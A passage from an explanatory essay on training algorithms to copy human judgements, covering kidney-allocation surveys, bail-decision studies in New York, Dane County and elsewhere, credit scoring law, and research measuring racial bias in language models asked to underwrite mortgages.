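The researchers then trained an allocation policy to pursue these goals and tested it on American records from 2019. Measured by the participants' weights, current policy achieved 66% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, and the new policy achieved 95%. Most of the improvement came from pursuing years of life, since a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain reached 92%. The finer weights added three points, but they did make a difference to some people. The transplant rate for patients from poor communities was 66.2% under the new policy and 60.8% under the simple rule.

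A county that asks its residents where to set its cut-off for bail is also asking about results for the whole system. Their answers would not help it decide whether Daniel's two missed court dates should count against him.

### Records, experts and language models

Judgements can come from court files as well as surveys. Court files record decisions by people with real responsibility for the outcome, whereas survey answers don't determine who receives a kidney. But the files contain only the cases that came up. If most defendants who missed court also had a charge pending, a program can't separate the effects of the two on the judge's decision. Survey designers can avoid this problem by varying one feature at a time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 pairs of kidney patients from an earlier survey. Nine pairs differ in a single feature, and the other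 five set features against each other.

Another approach derives a principle that people can read from experts' verdicts. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that scores each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. Some of the cases are about whether a car should take control from its driver. In one, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 2 points higher on staying in the lane and 2 points lower on respecting the driver's autonomy, and the verdict is that the car should take over. In another, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the verdict is that the car should leave the driver alone.

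The program starts with a principle that permits every action. It then tightens the principle, adding alternative clauses where necessary, until it excludes every wrong answer and still includes every right one. After these two cases, one action is preferable to another if it is better for lane-keeping, or at most slightly worse for both lane-keeping and autonomy. After six cases, the principle has five clauses, one of which allows the car to stop a driver from speeding unless that would put someone at greater risk of harm.

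GenEth handles exceptions differently from a model with fitted weights. Suppose experts would release Daniel but detain another defendant who faces the same charge and also missed two court dates. A weighted model would treat the difference as random. GenEth would register a contradiction, and the experts would have to name a feature that distinguishes the cases, such as the reason for the absence, or change one of their verdicts. The result is a stated principle, but the evidence for it is still the judgement of particular people.

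To test the principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four fields to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time, while the other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Anderson and Anderson deliberately limit the method, because they hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. That would rule out many of the choices in the kidney surveys.

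Language models are a third source. A designer can prompt one by describing the two patients and asking who should get the kidney. The answer reflects whatever the model learned in training, and nobody can say whose judgement it copies. The designer can instead *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on examples of human judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes an early attempt called Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online.

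Fine-tuning can work with far less data. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,960 kidney choices, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more choices from each person. Fine-tuning raised the best model's agreement with those choices from 58%, not much better than guessing, to 77%. A decision tree trained only on the same 3,960 choices reached 78%. Neither figure could have come close to 100%, because a single model had to predict the choices of 132 people who disagreed with one another.

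Zilberstein and colleagues gave newer language models each participant's answers and written explanations. The best model matched 79.2% of the test answers, and simple weights matched 82.3%. With 13 participants and ten questions each, the gap is about four answers, so it doesn't show that weights are better. But when a short list of features describes every case, a language model seems to add little. It might add more when an important fact, such as Daniel's hospital visits, appears only in the written file.

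### What "accuracy" means

All of these percentages measure agreement with people. When a model of Helen is 90% accurate, it picks the patient she picked in nine out of ten unseen pairs, and nobody has checked whether she picked the right one. If she is unfair to drinkers, a more accurate model will reproduce that unfairness more closely. Agreement is also limited because people don't always give the same answer when they see the same pair again.

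A model can score well overall and still do badly on hard cases. If 80 of 100 test pairs are easy and the model gets them all right, it could flip a coin for the other 20 and still score 90% on average. In the heart study, the models agreed with participants on 75.8% of test questions. When the researchers forgave errors in which the model had preferred the wrong option by 0.1 points or less, agreement rose to 91.2%. So most of the disagreements were over options that the model scored as close, and a hospital would most want advice on close calls.

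Some developers, including the Delphi team, have said that their models only describe what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, objects that a model which gives moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection is strongest when an institution acts on the output. For example, if a matching algorithm uses a survey finding that most people would choose one patient over another, the second patient keeps waiting because of that finding.

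### Why leaving out race is not enough

Most participants in the kidney-exchange study did not consider race an acceptable reason to favour a patient, so the descriptions never mentioned it. Freedman also suggested that policymakers could screen out such features even if the public wanted them. Leaving race out means that participants can't hold it against a patient and the program can't directly learn a weight for it. But Freedman and colleagues say this only reduces the problem, because subtler bias may remain.

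The difficulty is greatest with records of real decisions, since the people who made them could usually see whom they were judging. Suppose a judge sets bail at $2,000 for most defendants and $500 more for members of one racial group. The designers delete race from the files but keep the postcode. If the group makes up 80% of defendants in one postcode and 20% elsewhere, average bail is $2,400 in the first area and $2,100 in the rest. A model trained on these files will set bail $300 higher for people who live in the first area. That increase is over half of the judge's penalty, and it also applies to residents from other groups, whom the judge did not penalise.

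Choices made in a survey that never mentions race can still affect racial groups unequally. If 30% of patients in one group drink heavily and 15% in another, a penalty for drinking will fall on twice as large a share of the first group. Some people would call that fair, because the participants judged drinking and not race. Others would want to know why the rates differ before they let drinking count. Deleting race from the descriptions doesn't address their concern, and it can make the gap harder to see. To measure the gap, a hospital has to record each patient's race, even if the program that ranks the patients never uses it.

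## What happens when a machine copies judges' bail decisions?

Researchers can only check a model of kidney choices against more choices. They can also check a model of bail decisions against outcomes, because bail files record whether each released defendant came back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used files from New York City to build one model that predicted judges' decisions and another that predicted whether defendants would come back to court. They then compared both models with the judges' actual decisions.

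### Two models from the same files

The files covered 758,027 people arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 whose cases reached a decision about release. The researchers trained two models using each person's age, current charge and criminal record, including any court dates missed in earlier cases, but not race. The first model predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date. The second, a "predicted judge", predicted whether the judge would release the defendant. The researchers tested both models on cases not used in training.

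The second label, which the copy learned as "the judge's decision", depended partly on how much money the defendant had. The researchers treated each bail decision as either release or jail, so a defendant who couldn't raise the money counted as jailed. Judges consider what a defendant can pay when they set an amount, but they can get this wrong, and Daniel's judge may have expected him to find the $2,000.

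New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers mainly measured success by missed court dates. They call these "crime" for short, which makes some of their results easy to misread. The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The judges don't seem to have picked the safest people to release. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants rated riskiest by the first model, and 56.3% of those they released from this group missed a court date.

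Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by strictness and found that the stricter judges did not simply jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient group jailed more people than the most lenient group. All of the extra people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did, and the rest came from every level of risk. This suggests that judges weren't releasing high-risk defendants just because they saw the risk and thought jail was worse. If they were, a stricter judge would accept less risk and jail the riskiest of those defendants first.

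### What would the jailed defendants have done?

If Daniel waits in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court, so nobody can check whether a model that would have released him was right. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the judges' decisions determine which outcomes the files contain.

The problem arises only when the model would have released someone whom a judge jailed. In the opposite case, the files show what happened after the defendant's release. So the researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and used the model only to choose which of them to jail.

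The researchers could then compare the model with the stricter judges, because defendants in New York get a judge more or less by chance, depending on who is working in the courtroom. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The stricter judges' results show what humans achieved by jailing more people from such a group, and the researchers could work out what the model would have achieved by jailing the same number.

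The model starts from the most lenient judges' choices, so this comparison would mislead if those judges were unusually good at telling who could safely be released. To check, the researchers used the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges' releases don't seem to have been unusually safe.

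The study's main figures come from a simulation in which the model also releases people whom the judges jailed. With the same number of people in jail, it produced 24.7% fewer missed court dates. With the same number of missed dates, it put about 42% fewer people in jail. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who went free. If judges jailed every young man with a gang tattoo, and such tattoos predicted missed dates but weren't recorded in the files, the simulation would underestimate how often those men would miss court if released. Even under the harshest assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, 58% of the reduction in missed dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained.

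### How well the copy did

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the predicted judge in the same way. They took the people whom the most lenient judges had released, then simulated jailing some of them, starting with those the predicted judge rated most likely to be jailed. Its training data did not include who returned to court after release.

The most lenient group of judges jailed 171 of every 1,000 defendants. The next group jailed 66 more per 1,000, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing people prevents some missed dates even if the judge picks them at random, so methods should be compared by how many missed dates they prevent for the number of people they jail.

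| Who picks the extra people to jail | Extra people jailed, per 1,000, to cut missed dates by 9.9% | Cut in missed dates from jailing 66 more per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 66 | 9.9% |
| Predicted judge | 47 | 13.4% |
| Model of defendants | 28 | 20.1% |

The copy needed 19 fewer people in jail than the judges did, and the model of defendants needed 38 fewer, so by this measure the copy achieved half of the model's improvement over the judges. By the measure in the last column, it achieved about a third. The copy also beat the judges in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, where the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates.

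A copy of many judges averages out the differences between them as well as each judge's own noise. Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, has written elsewhere that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant. To test whether pooling judges explained the result, the researchers trained a separate copy on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These copies also beat the groups of real judges, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

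The researchers set how many defendants to jail, and the copy chose which ones. A court that used the copy would have to decide how strict to make it. In New York, the strictest group of judges released about 61% of defendants, while the most lenient released 83%. Averaging the two rates wouldn't give the court a reason to prefer the result.

### Why a copy can beat its original

The psychologist Robyn Dawes called this effect *judgmental bootstrapping* in 1971. The judge improves by following a model of her own judgement, as if pulling herself up by her bootstraps.

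Suppose a judge has 200 defendants and room in jail for 100. Half of the defendants have missed court before, and 40 of those 100 would do so again. Of the 100 with clean records, 10 would miss court. The judge jails 70 people from the first group and 30 from the second, but her choices within each group depend on her mood and on how people look, which have nothing to do with who will come back. Of the people she releases, 12 of the 30 from the first group and 7 of the 70 from the second miss court, for a total of 19. A machine trained to copy her decisions learns that she jails people from the first group more often, so it ranks them all above the second group and fills the jail with them. Everyone it releases has a clean record, and 10 miss court. The machine nearly halves the number of missed dates by following only the judge's general tendency.

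Suppose another judge also jails 70 people from one group and 30 from the other, but is good at telling who would miss court. Her 70 include 38 of the 40 in that group who would miss court, and her 30 include 9 of the 10 in the other. Only three people miss court under her decisions, but ten would under a copy of her. A copy of either judge would be the same, because the files don't contain whatever the second judge saw.

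So a machine copy of a judge does better than the judge when the information missing from the files misleads the judge more than it helps. The New York results suggest that this was true of the judges on average. This conflicts with a common assumption in economics that people depart from their usual practice because they know something useful.

Averaging leaves a judge's habits in place, however. According to *Man and machine*, the New York judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. That may be why the copy did much worse than the model of defendants.

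The researchers could tell that the copy improved on the judges because they had a record of who came back to court. But anyone with that record can train a model directly on it to predict who will return, and in New York this worked better. A copy would be more useful where nobody can record the outcome that matters, such as whether a sentence was just, but then nobody could check whether the copy had removed noise or good judgement.

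### Were the judges aiming at something else?

Suppose a woman is likely to miss court, but a judge releases her because she is the only carer for two small children. If she missed her court date, the release would be a mistake by the study's measure, though many people would call it mercy. A machine that copies judges' usual decisions but not exceptions like this one may get more people to court without being more just.

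Kleinberg and colleagues call the general problem *omitted payoff bias*. A model can appear to beat a person by doing well on one aim when the person is pursuing several. They chose to study bail partly for this reason. A judge passing sentence must consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a better prediction of reoffending doesn't make a better sentence. New York law allowed only one aim at a bail hearing, and a defendant's job or family counted only as evidence of whether the defendant would return to court. Under that law, the carer's release can be called a mistake, but this doesn't settle whether it was morally wrong.

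The researchers checked whether the judges had other aims. New York judges might still quietly consider the risk of new crimes, as judges in most states are supposed to. But if the courts had jailed no more people and chosen those most likely to miss court, re-arrests would also have fallen by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A concern for public safety therefore doesn't explain the judges' choices.

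The files didn't cover jobs or families, so the researchers turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Half of the 16 judges, picked at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing everything they cared about would not have needed the guidelines.

This is fairly weak evidence, because judges may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. Albright studied Kentucky, where a policy introduced in June 2011 recommended that judges not require money bail when a defendant's predicted risk was low or moderate. The predictions stayed the same, but the recommendation increased the use of lenient bail by 50%. Albright suggests that it gave judges "cover" if a release went wrong. If so, some judges had been setting money bail partly to avoid blame. A machine trained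 on their earlier decisions would reproduce this pattern, even though nobody would blame the machine for a bad release.

*Man and machine* describes a later analysis of the New York data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who assumed less about what the judges wanted. His conclusions are more modest than the headline figures suggest, and probably safer. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Using it for all decisions could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct.

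### What the New York study found on race

About 82% of the defendants in the New York data were Black or Hispanic. Under the judges' decisions, members of minority groups made up 88.9% of the people in jail. Under the model of defendants, which had no data on race, they made up 90.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and let the model jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had. This preserved almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Under a stricter limit, no minority group could make up a larger share of the jail population than of all defendants. The model's decisions still led to fewer missed dates than the judges' had.

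Such a limit requires the court to use race when it decides. Two defendants with the same predicted risk could get different results because the court had already jailed as many people from one group as the limit allowed. The designers would have to decide whether making the jail population less unequal justifies that difference, because they can't get the answer from the files.

These results are for the model of defendants, and a model that copies judges may well do worse. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia were biased against Black defendants. Both Black and white judges showed this bias, and it was substantially greater among inexperienced and part-time judges. The researchers think the judges made biased predictions rather than acting from prejudice. That distinction may matter when we assess the judges, but a model that copies them could inherit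 the bias either way, even if race were deleted from the files.

### When judges overrule a score

A court can keep its judges and give them an algorithm's predictions, hoping that they will correct these using facts the algorithm leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation, and often override the recommendation. For each judge, the researchers compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. Because the shares are equal, any difference reflects how well the judge predicts misconduct rather than how lenient the judge is.

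Overriding the algorithm left 90% of judges with worse results than the algorithm's. For nearly 70% of judges, the overrides were no better than random. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Some of the weaker judges' errors look like noise. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

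The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also built models of the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their decisions, as the New York results suggest they would, but the best judges did better than theirs. This need not contradict the New York study, which compared models of individual judges with groups of judges rather than with the judge each model was based on, so a few excellent judges could have gone unnoticed.

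Bootstrapping therefore seems to help with most judges but to fail with the best ones, whom a court would most like to copy. The best judges appear to rely on facts that aren't in the files. In a survey, they said they gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than the weaker judges did. The weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

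A court could record more of what the best judges look at. *Man and machine* reports that a model predicted these judges' decisions better when the researchers added details from case reports, such as whether a defendant was homeless. But a court that wanted to copy the best judges would still need data on outcomes to identify them. They resembled the other judges in politics and years of experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement, and the researchers could identify them only by looking at what happened to the people they released.

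### The Dane County trial

The most direct evidence about risk scores comes from an experiment in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests there. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the defendant's scores from the PSA, the nine-factor tool, and a recommendation based on them. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay. The main analysis counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature, and releasing on a signature someone who was then arrested again.

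This trial has the selective labels problem too, but random assignment solves part of it. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Some unknown number of them would stay out of trouble if released, and that number should be about the same in both halves because the cases were divided at random. If the judge releases 600 such people without the scores and 590 with them, the scores have led to about ten more unnecessary demands for cash bail, whatever the unknown number is.

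The scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the overall error rate stayed the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which it would be best to show the recommendation. Showing it only in those cases, mostly ones with high scores, would have reduced errors by just one percentage point.

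They then estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the recommendation automatically. The trial included no such cases, so they could only calculate a range, but the range showed that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to choose between cash bail and release based on the facts the PSA uses. Llama 3 is several generations old and was given none of the details a judge would hear in court, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full case file.

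The conclusion that the machines did worse depends on how one weighs the two errors. For releases followed by a new arrest, the differences between the judge and the machines were generally too small to be sure of. The judge was clearly better than the PSA overall only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At the lower weightings the researchers tried, neither was clearly better. The results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

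Neither the PSA nor Llama 3 had been trained on this judge's decisions, so the trial didn't test what happens when a machine copies a judge. But it is relevant to whether machines should copy judges. If a judge does at least as well as a standard risk score, human judgement at bail hearings is more worth copying than the New York study suggests.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation may be that the studies tested different tools. *Man and machine* warns that results for one tool may not apply to another. The New York model could combine facts in complicated ways, while the PSA adds up points for nine factors. Yet a simpler statistical formula also beat the New York judges. The New York model also isn't obviously better at ranking people by risk. Given one released defendant who missed court and another who didn't, it rated the first as riskier about 71% of the time. The review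 cites figures between 64% and 73% for six tools used before trial, including the PSA. These figures cover different places and outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that tool quality explains everything.

The strictness of the cut-off may matter more. In New York and in the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers compared judges and algorithms at equal rates of release or detention. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations had their own cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. A different cut-off might have improved the PSA's results with the same predictions.

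The studies also measured different outcomes. The New York study mainly counted missed court dates, which a court can record itself, while the main Dane County analysis counted new arrests, which depend partly on where the police spend their time. The New York figures assume that the court always follows the model, but the Dane County judge saw the recommendation and still went against it in more than a quarter of cases. *Man and machine* points out that a tool can outperform judges in a simulation and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice. The review concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most.

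The results could also differ because the judges differed in skill. If the Dane County judge belonged to the skilled minority that Angelova and colleagues found elsewhere, a score would have done little to improve the judge's decisions. Researchers could test this with existing data, because Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can assess any system that gives an answer in every case, including a copy of the judge. The copy should make fewer errors than the judge if the judge is typical, and more if the judge is unusually good.

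## What happens when a machine copies lenders' loan decisions?

Lenders, like courts, record what their staff decided and what happened afterwards, so they can train a model to copy the decisions or to predict the outcomes. Lenders faced this choice decades before courts did, and for most everyday loans they chose to predict repayment. They have repeatedly returned to copying, though, usually when they have few repayment records.

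### From character to credit scores

Loan officers used to judge applicants mainly on their character. In 1912 the banker J. P. Morgan told a committee of Congress that character came before money or property. An officer who knew an applicant's family and employer could learn a lot that no form recorded. He could also reject applicants because of the church they belonged to and justify it as a judgement of their character.

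In 1941 the economist David Durand compared repaid loans with loans that had gone bad to find which facts about a borrower separated the two. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell scoring systems built on this idea, and in 1989 it launched the FICO score, which many American lenders still use. Such a score is a form of outcome prediction, because the label is whether the borrower repaid rather than a loan officer's opinion of the borrower.

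Engineers returned to copying in the 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. American Express issued a charge card with no preset spending limit, so staff called authorisers had to decide whether to allow unusual purchases, often while the customer waited in the shop. Engineers interviewed the best authorisers and turned their reasoning into hundreds of rules. The resulting program, the Authorizer's Assistant, recommended a decision to the authoriser on duty.

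This kind of copying was better than training a model on old decisions in two ways. It copied the best authorisers instead of the average, and it copied their stated reasons, so a manager could read a rule and remove it. But a company can tell who its best authorisers are only if it knows which customers later failed to pay. With that record, it can predict non-payment directly instead of copying its staff. The same objection applied to copying New York's judges.

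### How American law separates judging from scoring

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, recognises two kinds of system for evaluating borrowers. One is a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". For a system to qualify, the lender must build it by comparing creditworthy applicants with uncreditworthy ones, use accepted statistical methods, and recheck it periodically. The regulation classes every other system as "judgmental".

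The distinction between statistically sound and judgmental systems matters legally only if the system considers an applicant's age, according to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*. A statistically sound system may give points for age, as long as it doesn't penalize applicants for being 62 or older. A judgmental system may consider age only where it bears on something specific, such as whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan.

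A judgmental system is still judgmental, not statistical, after a lender automates it. BankersOnline notes that a lender may legally automate its decisions with a system that fails the statistical test. A model trained on officers' approvals would probably fail it, because the model compares applicants the officers approved with applicants they rejected, and nobody has checked which of them were creditworthy. So the regulation would treat a machine copy of loan officers much as it treats the officers.

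A legal dispute shows what copying can look like in practice. In 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

According to the attorney general, Earnest's underwriters could override its model's recommendations until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. People had also chosen the model's variables and weights by hand. Until September 2017 these included the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. In 2019 Earnest began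 offering loans to current students. The attorney general alleged that the company had designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier decisions.

The settlement contains no explanation for this, but a lender might be tempted to do it because a new product has no repayment history and students may not start repaying for years. Old decisions on a similar product are available immediately.

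### The same applicants, two labels

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It sorts them by income and debts into five bands, with 200 people from each group in every band. Within each band, the two groups are equally likely to repay. Like Ruth's second lender, this one breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, so it would profit from lending to anyone in the top three bands. But its loan officers have held group B to a stricter standard.

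| Band | Would repay (both groups) | Officers' decision, group A | Officers' decision, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | 80% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | 92% | Approve | Refuse |
| 4 | 95% | Approve | Approve |
| 5 | 98% | Approve | Approve |

The officers approved 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. Of the 200 people they refused in group B's middle band, 184 would have repaid.

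A model trained on these approvals will learn the stricter bar if its data include each applicant's group or postcodes that reveal it. It will then match every decision in the files, which makes it 100% accurate by the usual measure, but it will also refuse the next 184 good borrowers who fall short of that bar.

If the data contains nothing that indicates an applicant's group, the model can't distinguish the middle-band applicants whom officers approved from those they refused, so it has to treat them all alike. At a lender with more applicants from group A, approving the whole band matches more of the old decisions, and the bias disappears. At a lender with more from group B, refusing the whole band matches more of them, and the stricter bar now applies to everybody. The outcome depends on who applied in the past, regardless of who deserves a loan.

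Suppose a model is trained on repayment instead. The officers' bias affected who got a loan, but not whether a given borrower repaid it. The files cover 1,000 loans, including 200 to group A's middle band, and 92% of those 200 were repaid. If the model judges both groups by the same facts, it will also approve group B's middle band.

This correction relies on the middle band meaning the same thing in both groups. That is true in the example, but the lender can't check it, because it never lent to anyone in group B's middle band. Lee (2019), in *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions*, points out more generally that nobody can know whether people refused a loan would have defaulted. This is the selective labels problem again. The bail researchers could partly avoid it because chance largely decided which judge a defendant saw, but many lenders have no similar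 source of randomness.

A few exceptions in the files can make matters worse. Suppose the officers did lend to 20 people in group B's middle band, and the model treats the two groups separately. If the 20 all had wealthy relatives ready to help, which the files don't mention, they may all have repaid, and the model will underestimate the band's risk. The lender will find out when some of the new borrowers default. If the 20 were instead friends of the branch manager and six defaulted, the model will estimate the risk at 30% and refuse the whole band. The lender won't discover this error, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

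A lender can get the missing information by making some loans it would normally refuse. By Ruth's figures, the lender gains $2,000 on each loan repaid and loses $18,000 on each default. If it made 100 test loans to band 2 and 80% of the borrowers repaid, it would lose about $200,000. If 92% repaid, it would make $40,000 and learn that it had been wrong about them. The test would also damage the credit records of the borrowers who defaulted.

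Repayment can also reflect unfairness outside lending. Lee points out that discrimination by employers may make minority borrowers' incomes less stable. A model could then predict their defaults correctly and still carry the effects of that discrimination into lending.

Even so, a model's decisions are easier to investigate than a loan officer's. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the model again, and can see which outcome its designers trained it to predict. Loan officers may not know why they refused someone, or may lie about it. The model has this advantage only if the law makes lenders keep it and its training data.

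### How biased are the decisions a machine would copy?

The harm a machine does by copying lenders' decisions depends on how biased those decisions were. The raw racial gap in American mortgage refusals is large. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants.

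Most of a gap like this may come from differences in applicants' finances. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential data on mortgage applications and found that minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the value of the property. The government's automated underwriting systems, which have no information on race, were also less likely to recommend them for approval. After the researchers accounted for recorded risk factors, a gap of one to two percentage points in refusal rates remained, and factors missing from their data explained at least some of it.

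If these findings are right, a model trained on recent mortgage decisions would inherit a fairly small bias on average, and replacing loan officers with a race-blind prediction would leave most of the gap. It isn't safe to assume that either result holds for older files or for lenders who gave their staff more freedom. Some branches could also be much more biased than the average.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same loan officer at the same bank. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller, but the gaps in cost were slightly larger. Automation may not explain these differences, because lenders who automate may differ in other ways. The smaller gaps in access fit the view in the FDIC's *Fair Lending Implications*, guidance from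 a federal banking regulator, that a well-developed scoring system can reduce discrimination by making treatment more uniform. But uniform treatment helps only if the standard is fair, and a machine that copied biased officers would apply their bias uniformly.

### Language models as loan officers

A language model can assess a mortgage file without being trained on a lender's records. To test whether language models treat applicants equally, researchers have given them pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's race, or in something that suggests race.

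*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Large language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was largest for applicants with low credit scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed almost all of the difference in approvals.

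A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), tested several generations of models and added names and locations that only suggested the applicant's race. The disparities appeared again, and simple changes to the instructions again reduced them. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. A language model can therefore roughly copy loan officers' decisions without being built to do so.

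Agarwal and colleagues got more troubling results when they tested instructions. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Each model judged every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. The researchers also tried adding instructions, including one to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics and one to act as a fair-lending examiner.

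The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points. A positive number means more refusals for the minority neighbourhood.

| Model | No added instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Act as an examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama adapted for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

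The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was white. No instruction narrowed the gap for all four models. A third instruction, to be fair and obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 percentage points.

The models' reasons for refusal also differed by neighbourhood, even when the decisions were the same. Mistral refused the two versions of the applications at nearly the same rate. Among applications it refused in both versions, it gave the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of the versions with a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York and 7.7% of those with a white one. The finance model cited the applicant's credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, though the files contained no credit history.

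Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, so that applicants can correct a mistake or improve their chances. Giving "other" as the reason doesn't help them do either. Human staff also have trouble giving useful reasons. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that when Earnest's employees couldn't find the real reason for a refusal in a drop-down menu, they picked a different one.

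The models' reasons didn't closely match those of the original lenders. Agarwal and colleagues divided the number of reasons that the model and lender shared by the total number of different reasons they gave between them. If a lender cited debt, and a model cited debt, collateral and lack of cash, the score would be one third. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. A model may therefore refuse similar applicants to those the lenders refused without giving similar reasons.

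These results may not apply to the models a lender would use today. All four models are small, three date from 2024, and the finance model is adapted from one of those three. They had to decide without credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a different format from the one most of the models had learned, which could have weakened the effect of the instructions. These differences may explain why instructions worked in Bowen and colleagues' study but not in this one. A lender would learn more from similar experiments on the leading models of late 2026 than from either set of results.

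The files in this experiment stated the neighbourhood's minority population as a percentage. A lender doesn't need to give a model that number, and leaving it out would be safer than asking the model to ignore it. But an address or a name can still suggest race. Checking approvals alone may also miss a tendency that hasn't yet changed any decisions, so *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which uses names to signal race, measures both the model's decision and how close it came to the opposite one.

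### When is an unequal effect illegal?

A model trained on a lender's old approvals can produce worse outcomes for some racial groups even if nobody at the lender intends it. The lender's legal position therefore depends on whether the law forbids only intentional discrimination or also unjustified unequal effects, known as *disparate impact*.

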